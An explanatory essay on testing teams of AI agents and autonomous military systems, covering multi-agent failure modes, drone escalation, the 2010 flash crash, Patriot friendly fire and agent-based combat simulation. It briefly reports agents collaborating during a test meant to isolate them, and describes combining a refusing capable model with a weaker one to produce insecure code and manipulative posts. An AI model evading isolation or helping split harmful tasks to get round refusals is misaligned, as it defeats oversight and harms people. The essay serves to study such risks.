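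*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines what such teams mean for military testing. It draws on 240 test practices extracted from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and on interviews with about a dozen experts. Engineers normally test the parts of a system first and then concentrate on the connections between them. This saves work if each part behaves much the same in the system as it did alone, and if the engineers know what passes through each connection.

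Conventional components exchange data in a format that engineers fixed during design, whereas language-model agents exchange text that one agent writes while the system is running and another interprets. A tester who examines the receiving agent alone has to invent its input, which may be quite different from what the sending agent later writes. If the agents share a memory, a change in that memory can alter how all of them behave at once.

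Richard and colleagues describe four ways that teams of agents complicate testing: emergence within the system, joint inconsistency, propagation and configuration. They did no experiments of their own, so they infer these difficulties mainly from the properties of agents and of existing test methods.

**Emergence within the system** means that the system as a whole produces behaviour, which may be a new capability or goal, that nobody can trace to a particular component. In an independent investigation published in August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had collaborated during a test meant to isolate them.

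**Joint inconsistency** means that the agents' outputs are valid separately but contradict each other when combined. Richard and colleagues illustrate it with a planning system whose orchestrator receives a campaign objective. One subagent plans supplies, another plans strikes, and the third plans the collection of intelligence. Suppose the objective requires an attack on a bridge and the subagents return these plans:

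| Subagent | Plan | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Deliver fuel to the artillery's base on day 3 | The artillery does not move before then |
| Strikes | Move the artillery forward on day 1 and fire on day 2 | The artillery already has fuel |
| Intelligence | Photograph the bridge on day 3 | Nobody attacks before day 4 |

A reviewer who accepted each plan's assumption would approve all three, but the plans fail together because the artillery has no fuel to move on day 1 and the attack would take place a day before anyone photographed the target. If each plan passed its own review 95 per cent of the time, all three would pass 86 per cent of the time, but this figure doesn't measure whether they fit together. A workable plan would have the artillery move on day 4 and fire on day 5, but none of the subagents had a reason to look for it.

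Richard and colleagues point out that human staffs used to coordinate such plans by talking to each other, and that using an orchestrator instead removes the check those conversations provided. Software could easily compare the dates if every plan listed its assumptions in a fixed form, but this is harder when the plans are in prose and leave some assumptions unstated.

The orchestrator could also give every subagent the same dates at the start. That would remove the conflict, but a wrong date would spoil all three plans. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a similar problem in teams whose members answer separately before a program combines their answers. If their errors are correlated, for example through shared training data, the result is a confidently wrong consensus. Suppose five agents each answer two-option questions correctly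 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time, and all five are wrong about once in 3,000 questions. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and every wrong answer is unanimous.

**Propagation** occurs when an error passes from agent to agent and seems more credible each time it is repeated. An agent analysing intelligence might write that a photograph possibly shows two launchers. The next agent leaves out "possibly" in its summary, and the orchestrator plans an attack on the launchers as confirmed targets.

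According to Richard and colleagues, whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent that receives an error catches it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise passes it to everyone who reads its output. If each agent has one reader, an error leads to an average of 0.4 further errors at the next step, so it tends to die out. If each agent has three readers and still catches 60 per cent of errors, the average is 1.2 and errors tend to multiply.

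**Configuration** covers these connections and the other choices made in assembling a team. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of framework, the software that organises the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. A tester therefore needs to know which framework a team uses as well as which model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a new model version can fundamentally change a team's behaviour, and that any agent that receives a software update needs testing again.

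The four pathways overlap. For example, a bad configuration can produce joint inconsistency. Joint inconsistency is also emergent in the sense used here, because a contradiction needs at least two statements, but anyone who reads the three plans side by side can explain it.

### Experiments on language-model teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent frameworks. With help from expert annotators, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of tasks.

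Those rates come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and newer models may do much better. They also do not show how many failures teamwork caused. A single agent can misread a task or forget to check its answer, so misalignment between agents is the only kind of failure that clearly requires a team. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often perform only slightly better than single agents on popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

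*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed failed runs in which agents exchanged messages over several rounds, and classified the communication failures that arose. Because the study concentrated on runs that ended in a wrong answer, it cannot show how often these exchanges corrected a mistake.

Research on misuse compares a group with its members more directly. Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it will help with a harmful task. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025; preprint 2024) tested whether an adversary could get round this testing by dividing a task between a highly capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that is less likely to refuse. In some experiments a person divided the task, and in others the weaker model did.

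Combining a capable model with a weaker one produced harmful results, including insecure code and manipulative posts, much more often than using either model alone. Richard and colleagues report that in one experiment, attacks using both models succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The capable model seems to fail alone because it refuses, and the weaker one because it lacks the skill, so their individual success rates are a poor guide to the pair's.

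Jones and colleagues show that a system made of safe parts isn't necessarily safe. In their experiment, an adversary chose the goal and arranged the models to reach it, so the result doesn't show that agents develop harmful behaviour spontaneously. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also differs from a planning team in which an orchestrator directs subagents.

### Gains smaller than the noise

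A gap of 40 percentage points is hard to explain by luck, but most reported effects of teamwork are far smaller. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) were trying to compare two ways for agents to share notes about failed attempts when they discovered how large a gap can arise by chance. In one method, an agent reads a summary of earlier failures before it starts. In the other, the surrounding software warns the agent when it repeats an action from a failed attempt. A third group of agents worked without notes.

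They gave each group the same 100 customer-service tasks from an online shop, with two attempts at each, using the model Claude Haiku 4.5. On the first attempt there were no failures to share, so neither method could help or hinder. They then repeated the whole experiment. These are the differences in success on first attempts, in percentage points:

| Comparison | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
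| No notes minus warnings | +10 | 0 |
| Summaries minus no notes | +8 | −3 |
| Summaries minus warnings | +18 | −3 |

The 18-point gap in the first run was statistically significant by a standard test, even after correcting for three comparisons, but it disappeared in the second run. If Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had done only the first run, they could have reported that summaries work better than warnings, even though there was nothing yet to summarise.

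Such differences can arise because the model does not always give the same reply to the same request. The same model also plays the customer, and when the customer's opening message varies, the rest of the conversation can change too. On second attempts in the first run, when agents had notes to use, all three groups succeeded 54 per cent of the time.

Combining both runs, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy estimated that chance could plausibly produce a gap of up to 12 points in the cleanest comparison (no notes versus warnings) and up to about 15 in the others. They compared these limits with ten published gains from systems for coordinating agents. Seven of the gains were below 12 points, one was between 12 and 15, and two were above 15.

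Richard and colleagues cite this as a finding that seven of ten recent architectures have effects below run-to-run noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy are more careful and call their table "not a verdict". The noise limits come from one model and one set of tasks, while the published gains come from many models and tasks, and some of those gains are not success rates. In smaller trials, the noise gaps were about zero for airline tasks and as large as 20 points for a stronger model, so any of the seven small gains may be real in its own setting. The ten results come from eight papers, and two of them concern Reflexion, which Kaliyev and Maryanskyy describe as a single-agent method.

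Confirming a small improvement takes many tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that, when the success rate is near 50 per cent, reliably detecting a 5-point improvement takes 1,565 tasks for each system, or 1,003 if both systems attempt the same tasks. For a 20-point improvement, the corresponding numbers are 93 and 61. The benchmark they used has 114 tasks, so a single run can detect large effects but not the small ones that many papers report.

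The same problem affects claims of emergence, meaning claims that a team has a capability its members lack. Researchers usually test these claims by comparing the team's success rate with its members'. If the success rates of two teams can differ by 10 points with coordination switched off, a team's 10-point advantage over a single agent does not show that interaction caused it. A single conversation in which agents appear to invent a strategy together is not enough evidence that interaction produced the strategy, unless the strategy recurs more often than it does among agents that cannot communicate.

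Noise can also hide emergence. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found no reliable effect of sharing notes, but only 8 to 17 pairs of results in each comparison could have revealed one, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. If a team does something dangerous in 1 per cent of its runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't happen in any of 100 runs.

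## Separately built systems that meet in operation

The designer of a team of autonomous systems can run them all together and count how often each outcome occurs, even if a rare behaviour takes thousands of runs to appear. When the systems belong to different owners, often nobody can do this before they meet in use, because no engineer has all the programs and nobody has the job of testing them together.

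Bots that edit Wikipedia are a fairly harmless example. *Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017) describes pairs of bots that undid each other's edits for several years without anyone noticing. The bots followed the site's conventions, and their owners all wanted to improve the encyclopaedia. The bots' code was public, so anyone could have run two of them together beforehand, but Wikipedia has no central management to coordinate their owners.

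Yasseri and his colleagues also found that bots worked together much more efficiently in the German edition than in the Portuguese one, although the rules and technology were similar. Yasseri attributes this to differences between the people who run the bots. Someone who had watched only the German bots would have overestimated how efficiently the Portuguese ones worked together.

Armed forces keep secret the rules by which their drones respond, because an adaptive opponent could exploit them. Each side therefore knows its own policy *p* but has to guess the other's policy *q*. There may also be too many combinations of software versions to test. If ten owners each have three versions in service, the ten systems that meet on a given day could form any of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

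### Two moderate rules

Suppose two states, North and South, patrol their shared border with drones. North's system launches three drones for every two additional southern drones it detects, to keep a margin. South's system launches one for every additional northern drone it detects. Each state tests its system on a range, against drones that do not respond. When eight drones appear in these tests, North's system launches twelve and stops, and South's launches eight and stops.

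South then sends up eight drones for an exercise:

| Step | System that responds | New drones it detects | New drones it launches | Extra drones in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | South | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | North | 12 | 18 | 50 |
| 4 | South | 18 | 18 | 68 |
| 5 | North | 18 | 27 | 95 |

A rule's gain is the number of drones a side launches for each new drone it detects. North's gain is 1.5 and South's is 1. Each time both sides have responded, the next launch is 1.5 times as large, because 1.5 is the product of the two gains. The launches keep growing if the product is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. If South launched only one drone for every two it detected, the product would be 0.75, and the exchange would end with about 80 extra drones in the air.

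North's engineers could measure their rule's gain exactly and still not know whether the product of the two gains was above 1. The rule is safe with a neighbour whose gain is 0.5 but unsafe with one whose gain is 1. The Wikipedia bots each had a gain of about 1, since each undid one edit for every edit the other made, so their dispute continued without growing.

As a precaution, each state can keep its gain below 1, which it can check on its own range without knowing the other side's rule. If both do this, the product is also below 1. A state that does this alone accepts being outnumbered and may still not stop the growth. If South alone lowered its gain to 0.9, the product would still be 1.35.

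The example leaves out delays, detection errors and the limit that fleet size would eventually put on the growth. Its systems also respond in proportion to what they detect. Real rules may have thresholds, so a loop that dies out after a small disturbance may grow after a larger one.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading is a well-documented example of independent systems interacting. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, they then fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the report together. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its account of that afternoon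 and add their own analysis of who traded.

According to the regulators, an investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as protection against a fall. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a program began selling the contracts at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

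High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a minute, and other intermediaries bought some of the first contracts. Traders who exploit price differences between markets bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. The program sold 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

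At that point, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

Because its sales were tied to volume, the program sold faster as others traded more. Over the previous three days, about 5,900 contracts had changed hands each minute on average. At that pace, the program's 9 per cent rule would have led it to sell about 7,000 contracts in 13 minutes, a fifth of what it actually sold.

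But the rule was moderate by the measure used in the border example. Each contract the program sold added to the volume and so raised its sales in the next minute by 0.09 contracts. If the buyer resold the contract at once, that trade counted too. A contract would have to change hands more than eleven times within a minute for this loop to grow by itself, so the program probably needed other traders' activity to reach the speed it did.

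Falling prices could also lead to more selling. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can lower the price further and trigger the next order. The exchange had designed its pause to prevent this kind of cascade.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On the three earlier days, the high-frequency traders accounted for 34 per cent of the volume.

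Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers were willing to hold many contracts. As a group, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The two groups together could have absorbed less than a fifth of that difference, so the price had to fall until somebody else was willing to buy.

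The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. During the fall, this relationship was much the same as on the three earlier days for the high-frequency traders, but it changed for the market makers. A regulator who had studied the high-frequency traders from Monday to Wednesday would have had a good description of how they would trade during Thursday's crash, but would not have learned from it that a crash was coming.

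The high-frequency traders may still have done harm by behaving as they usually did. In ordinary trading, they made 34 per cent of the sales that immediately accepted the best available bid, but they sold 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts before the bid fell, so they often used up the remaining buy orders. The pattern was similar on the day of the crash. Shortly before the pause, they also rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price dropped significantly further.

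In a draft dated May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published paper is more cautious, noting that prices and holdings affect each other and not inferring causes from the way they move together. Its results make it unlikely that high-frequency traders set off the crash by suddenly changing how they traded, but do not show what would have happened if those traders had been absent or slower.

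### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Systems on the same side can also meet in ways that nobody tested. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot batteries, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot down both. On the night of 22 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, The Register (2004) recounts, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot.

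These two incidents made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the campaign, according to the Army Research Laboratory. Fox News reported that Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which fits a total of eleven engagements. The batteries seem to have done well at the task their crews had mainly prepared for, while endangering friendly aircraft nearby.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several contributing causes:

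| Part of the situation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Classification software | Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, were so wide that a Tornado descending towards its base met them |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado sent no reply to the battery's electronic query |
| Crew procedure | The crew followed rules of engagement that allowed them to fire in self-defence |
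| Battery's connections | Part of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf |
| Other aircraft and airspace | Routing and airspace control did not keep the Tornado clear of the danger |

According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no answer and fired. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, but FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working normally, so they could not have known that they were at risk.

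The two governments stressed different causes. US Central Command said that the failed equipment had led to the misidentification and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and that the factors included wide classification criteria and weak rules of engagement. The British explanation is more convincing because some aircraft will always have broken equipment, and a safe procedure has to allow for that.

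Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the inquiry's findings. "Autonomous" here refers to the battery's limited communications. FlightGlobal explains that missing communications equipment restricted the battery to this mode, but its newly trained operators still made the decision to fire. Automation was a separate concern for the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. SpaceNews reported that the panel thought Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that this probably contributed to the downing of friendly aircraft. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the inability to combine Patriot data with data from other sensors.

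Training had made the crews more dependent on what the system displayed. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air. That focus may have suited a battery expecting ballistic missiles, but the sky over Kuwait was full of friendly aircraft.

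In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, and the pilot responded by attacking the radar. Nobody was hurt. Both sides belonged to the same armed forces, but each treated the other as a threat because of what its own equipment showed. The exchange ended after one response, but it followed the same pattern as the first steps on the border.

### Damage before people can intervene

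Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it can do when it fails, before a person corrects it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long people take to stop it. By this reasoning, autonomous weapons may fail less often than other weapons under normal conditions and still be riskier, because each failure can do more damage.

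Suppose a launcher carries 16 missiles and can fire one every five seconds. A fault makes it attack friendly aircraft. The number of missiles it fires depends on the kind of human control:

- If an officer approves each launch, she can stop after seeing the result of the first missile.
- If she only supervises and takes 40 seconds to notice and stop it, the launcher fires eight.
- If she has no contact with it, the launcher can fire all 16.

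If 20 launchers that are out of contact share a fault, they can fire 320 munitions. Scharre calls this the aggregate damage potential of all the weapons of one type. He cites a real case in which eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line, because of a shared fault that testing had not revealed.

The Tornado case shows that a person may do little to prevent the first error. The Patriot crew approved the launch, but the symbol on their screen was wrong, and some of the communications equipment that might have helped them check it had not arrived. Scharre accepts that an operator may learn of a failure only after it happens. He assumes that she has enough information to judge the system's actions, and relies on her mainly to prevent the second error. Preventing the second error can also take time. The F/A-18 was lost eleven days after the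 Tornado, although the second incident may have had partly different causes.

When two systems escalate in response to each other, a supervisor may also be slower to notice a problem. In the border example, each system does what its owner designed it to do. An officer in the North sees 18 southern drones and a reply of 27, which is what the rule prescribes. To notice the problem, she would have to see that the numbers are growing from one round to the next.

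The faster the systems respond, the larger the launches become before the officers can intervene. Suppose the officers need ten minutes to understand what is happening and intervene. If each response takes one minute, North's last launch in that time consists of about 61 drones. If each takes 30 seconds, the last launch consists of about 461, or all North has left if that is fewer. Halving the response time doubles the number of rounds, and the launches grow by half in every round.

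Scharre also argues that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Testing can make accidents rarer but can't cover every combination of conditions. He recommends keeping a person in control wherever possible but acknowledges that this may be a disadvantage in combat. If one side's drones wait for approval and the other's do not, the slower side may lose drones while its officers decide. Each side therefore has a reason to shorten the time in which people could stop an accident.

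### Accidental escalation

The border example becomes more dangerous if the responses are attacks instead of patrols. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a UNIDIR paper, recounts an allegation by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, about a National Security Agency programme named MonsterMind. Snowden said there were signs that the programme could include an ability to strike back instantly at the source of malicious software. He warned that an error in such a system could lead to an accidental war.

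If an attacker routed the software through computers in a third country, the automatic reply would hit that country, and a similar system there might strike back. Snowden's claim does not prove that MonsterMind could do this, but Vignard notes that some automated responses to network threats are already too fast for people to observe or control as they occur.

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a web page that argues against such weapons, quotes RAND's finding that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in a wargame, an exercise in which players make decisions in an imagined conflict. RAND concluded that widespread use of AI and autonomous systems could make real crises unstable in the same way. The page gives no figures for how often the players escalated.

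A wargame can reveal a route to escalation that planners had overlooked. It is much weaker evidence of how likely that route is, because its designers decide what the machines do and its players risk nothing by escalating. The US National Security Commission on AI warned of "untested complexities of interaction" between AI systems on the battlefield. It also warned that people or machines could misread an opponent's signals. This can happen without autonomous weapons, but an automatic response leaves less time to correct the mistake.

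### Where the market comparison fails

The five-second trading pause in the flash crash suggests a similar remedy for military systems, briefly stopping them all when events move too fast. The exchange could pause trading because all E-mini trading took place on its platform. It could see every order, stop every trader at the same moment and decide how trading would restart. The market recovered after the pause, but that does not prove the pause caused the recovery.

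Opposing forces have no such authority above them. Neither side sees all of the other's orders, and the side that stops first has no guarantee that the other will follow. A missile strike also cannot be reversed, whereas exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards, as they did after the flash crash.

Even the exchange's authority was limited, because its pause applied only to the E-mini. The prices of some individual shares and funds continued to fall afterwards. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. Allied forces may be in a similar position. Their common command can order everyone to hold fire, but the order does not protect a friendly aircraft from a battery that cannot receive it.

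In another respect, a border is easier to calm than a market. If traders withdraw from a falling market, there are fewer buyers and the price may fall faster. On the border, one side can end the exchange by not responding. If North stops after its second launch, South answers that launch with 18 drones, detects nothing new and stops as well. That leaves 38 extra southern drones opposite 30 northern ones.

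North would be outnumbered by eight drones, which might be acceptable if holding back ended the exchange. But it would do so only if South's system responds solely to new drones. If the system also attacks whenever South has more drones than its opponent, North's restraint would trigger an attack. North cannot rule this out, because South keeps its rules secret.

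## Simulating many engagements

North cannot see the rules that South's drones follow, but it can guess several versions of them and simulate the border engagement with each version. An agent-based model is a simulation in which each agent follows its own rules and the overall result comes from their interactions. A single run takes little computing time, so analysts can repeat an engagement thousands of times with different opponents, terrain and chance events.

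In the 1990s the US Marine Corps asked Andrew Ilachinski, of the research organisation CNA, whether the science of complex systems could be applied to land warfare. He wrote a program, ISAAC, and later a larger one, EINSTein. In *A Concise User's Guide to ISAAC-FL*, he calls ISAAC a "toy model" that illustrates how features of combat can emerge from many local interactions. New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency built a similar model, MANA.

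### One step of a simulated battle

Williams (2014), in *Mathematical Analysis of Algorithms Within MANA*, sets out the calculations that MANA's users rarely see. The map is a grid, and each cell has values for height, cover, concealment and how fast an agent can cross it. Time advances in steps, and in each step an agent does roughly the following:

1. **Sense.** It detects some of the agents within sensor range, depending on terrain and chance.
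2. **Weigh.** It gives each cell it could move to a penalty, based on its goals.
3. **Move.** It usually takes the cell with the lowest penalty, with a small chance of taking another.
4. **Fire.** It shoots at an enemy within range, and a random number decides whether it hits.
5. **Update.** The program records casualties and new sightings, and the next step begins.

The goals are numerical weights, which users call the agent's personality. In simplified form, the penalty for a cell is

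penalty = sum over goals of (weight × average change in distance)

In many of CNA's studies, healthy agents were five times as likely to advance towards an enemy as towards a friend. Suppose an agent stands on a line between an enemy and a friend, with a weight of 5 for enemies and 1 for friends. A step towards the enemy brings it 1 unit closer to the enemy and 1 unit farther from the friend, so the penalty is −5 + 1 = −4. A step towards the friend has a penalty of +4. The agent chooses the step with the lower penalty, so it advances. Once the agent is injured, its weight for enemies might change to −5. The penalty is then +6 for a step towards the enemy and −6 for a step towards the friend, so it retreats.

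Users can add conditions to these weights. For example, an agent might attack only when it has a set numerical advantage, stop approaching friendly agents once enough are near, or wait for support before advancing.

Small choices in the formula change what the agents do. Gill pointed out that in early versions of MANA, an agent would manoeuvre against fifty enemies exactly as it would against one, because the penalty did not depend on how many it had detected. MANA now offers a second formula that takes the number into account, and Williams advises users to run both and see whether their conclusions change.

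### What average attrition misses

Older combat models don't include a map or individual soldiers. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations in which each side loses troops at a rate proportional to the number of enemies. The RAND model of reinforcements used the same rule. *EINSTein Goes to War* (Fredlake and Wang, 2008) lists the assumptions behind such equations: all the troops on a side are alike, everyone is within range of everyone else, and fire is spread evenly over the survivors. These assumptions suit trench warfare better than urban combat.

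Lauren (2001), in *Describing Rates of Interaction Between Multiple Autonomous Entities*, compared an agent-based simulation with a version of Lanchester's equations that added chance and let everybody shoot at everybody. The scenario resembled Mogadishu in 1993, where US troops tried to force their way through the streets. In the simulation, a small, well-armed Blue force crosses the map and tries to avoid a larger, scattered Red force. Red agents in groups of fewer than three seek company, and they attack only when they outnumber Blue locally by more than three. Lauren varied Red's firepower from a twentieth of Blue's to equal, and ran 600 battles at each value.

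The measure was how often, and how soon, Blue suffered four casualties. With strong Red weapons, nearly every MANA run reached that number. With weak ones, the number of runs that reached it was roughly proportional to Red's firepower raised to the power 1.88, so halving the firepower would eliminate almost three quarters of those runs. Lauren warns that the exponent could be anywhere from 1 to 2, depending on which points one fits. But in the runs that reached four casualties, the speed at which Blue lost them depended less on Red's firepower than in the Lanchester version, because Red agents made up for poor weapons by clustering.

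In MANA, weakening Red's weapons mainly made bloody battles rarer, whereas a planner who relied on average attrition would expect every battle to become somewhat milder. Most runs at a given setting had similar outcomes, but an occasional run had far more or far fewer casualties. Part of the effect on speed comes from how Lauren selected the runs. When weapons are weak, only battles in which Red happens to cluster reach four casualties, so the average speed covers only those battles.

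Lanchester's equations may still work well for large battles. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that equations of this kind depend on many small processes, such as ambushes and withdrawals, averaging out across a theatre of war. In a small engagement there are too few of these processes to average out, and the positions of the forces can decide the result.

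### Farming data

Data farming means running a model over many settings and studying the pattern of results. Amyot-Bourgeois and Nikolakakos describe its use with MANA at Canada's defence research agency, and note that the volume of data usually requires high-performance computers. According to Anderson's *Agent-based modelling in the New Zealand defence force* (2013), MANA omits physical details that probably have little bearing on the question so that it can run quickly and often.

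In the valley swarm example, the analyst first chooses the factors to vary and a range for each: the length of an inspection (1 to 4 minutes), the number of staggered decoys (0 to 12) and the flying time before the batteries reach their reserve (34 to 46 minutes). The wind varies at random, so the flight itself can take anything from 22 to 28 minutes, with all times in that range equally likely.

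With seven values of each factor, there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible settings. At 100 runs each, that is 34,300 runs. Adding factors soon makes this approach hopeless, since ten factors with seven values each give 282 million settings. A space-filling design instead spreads a small number of settings across the whole range. The one below, a Latin hypercube, uses each value of each factor exactly once, so it needs only seven settings and 700 runs:

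| Setting | Inspection (minutes) | Decoys | Battery (minutes) | Time spent stopped (minutes) | Expected share of runs that reach the far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 36 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 42 | 6 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 40 | 28 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 46 | 20 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 38 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 10 | 44 | 42 | 0% |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 34 | 24 | 0% |

(The stopped time includes the two launchers, so in setting 1 it is ten inspections of one minute.)

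No single factor explains the results. Setting 4 has the longest battery life but fails a third of the time, while setting 5 has eight minutes less and always succeeds. The results do follow the flying time, which is the battery time minus the time spent stopped. The line always gets across with at least 28 minutes of flying time and never does with fewer than 22. Settings 1 and 4 both leave 26 minutes, between these limits, so a second round of runs should concentrate on settings like these.

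The values also have to vary independently of each other. If the longest inspections always came with the most decoys, nobody could tell which had caused a failure.

The average over all seven settings is 48 per cent, but this isn't the swarm's chance of success, because the analyst chose the settings only to cover the range.

### Outcomes in two groups

Averaging can also mislead within a single setting, as with the two warships that a salvo either sinks or misses. In one of the CNA studies that Fredlake and Wang review, 45 defenders among rocks faced 60 regular and 60 irregular troops with tanks and infantry vehicles. The attackers overran the position in 70 per cent of runs. The analysts watched individual runs and noticed that the defence held when its few heavy machine gunners were lucky enough to survive the opening of the battle.

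Suppose that 35 defenders survive if the position holds and none if it falls, and compare two invented improvements:

| | Chance that the position holds | Survivors if it holds | Survivors if it falls | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 30% | 35 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Gunners better protected | 40% | 35 | 0 | 14 |
| Escape route prepared | 30% | 35 | 5 | 14 |

Protecting the gunners makes the position more likely to hold and adding the escape route does not, even though the two improvements look equal in the averages. A chart of all the runs would show the difference, because the results form two separate clusters. Protecting the gunners moves runs from one cluster to the other, while the escape route shifts one cluster slightly.

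Finding the cause of the split takes more work. In MANA, each run's random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and entering the same seed again reproduces the run exactly, so an analyst can replay an unusual battle step by step. The replay can suggest a cause, but to test it she has to change the suspected cause and run the battle again. The CNA analysts did this by adding machine guns in some versions and, in others, changing the defenders' personalities so that they protected the gunners until the tanks were out of action. They concluded that training and tactics mattered more than extra firepower.

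### Real machines among simulated ones

The results of the valley simulation depend on its input figures, such as how fast a cold battery drains. Real flights can supply those figures but are too slow and expensive to replace the simulation. At 40 minutes each, the 700 runs above would take 19 days of continuous flying, compared with 12 minutes on a computer that needs one second per run. Large exercises cost even more. Millennium Challenge, a three-week US exercise in 2002, involved 13,500 people and cost an estimated $250 million, which made it impractical to repeat a hundred times to see how the results varied.

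The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends combining three kinds of test:

- **Live** testing uses real machines in real surroundings.
- **Virtual** testing has real people operate simulated machines.
- **Constructive** testing simulates both the machines and the people.

In a combined test of the valley swarm, two real aircraft might fly over a range while a computer simulates the other ten. An officer at a console plays the opponent and places simulated decoys during the flight. The real aircraft receive their simulated neighbours' positions by radio, as they would from real ones. When a simulated aircraft stops to circle, the real ones have to wait, and the engineers can measure how much power they use in that time.

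The guidebook advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. Developers might also test the software in stages, first on a simulated aircraft, then on a small drone and then on a specially equipped fighter, before installing it in the intended aircraft. This catches many faults while a crash is still cheap, although the small drone may fly too differently from the final aircraft for all its results to apply.

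A combined test is no more realistic than its simulated parts. If the ten simulated aircraft never lose a radio message, the two real ones will have radio trouble only between themselves. The guidebook also describes a "reality gap", in which a simulation leaves out uncertainties and interactions that matter in the real world. Running the system's own decision software in the simulation narrows the gap, because the engineers no longer have to imitate that software. But some decision software runs only in real time, so even an entirely simulated flight through the valley takes the full 40 minutes.

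For these reasons the guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too heavily. It also recommends checking that simulated and live results have similar variation as well as similar averages. Checking the variation matters when outcomes fall into two separate groups, because a model in which 10 or 11 defenders survived each battle would match the average of 10.5 but be wrong about every battle.

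### What agreement with the past proves

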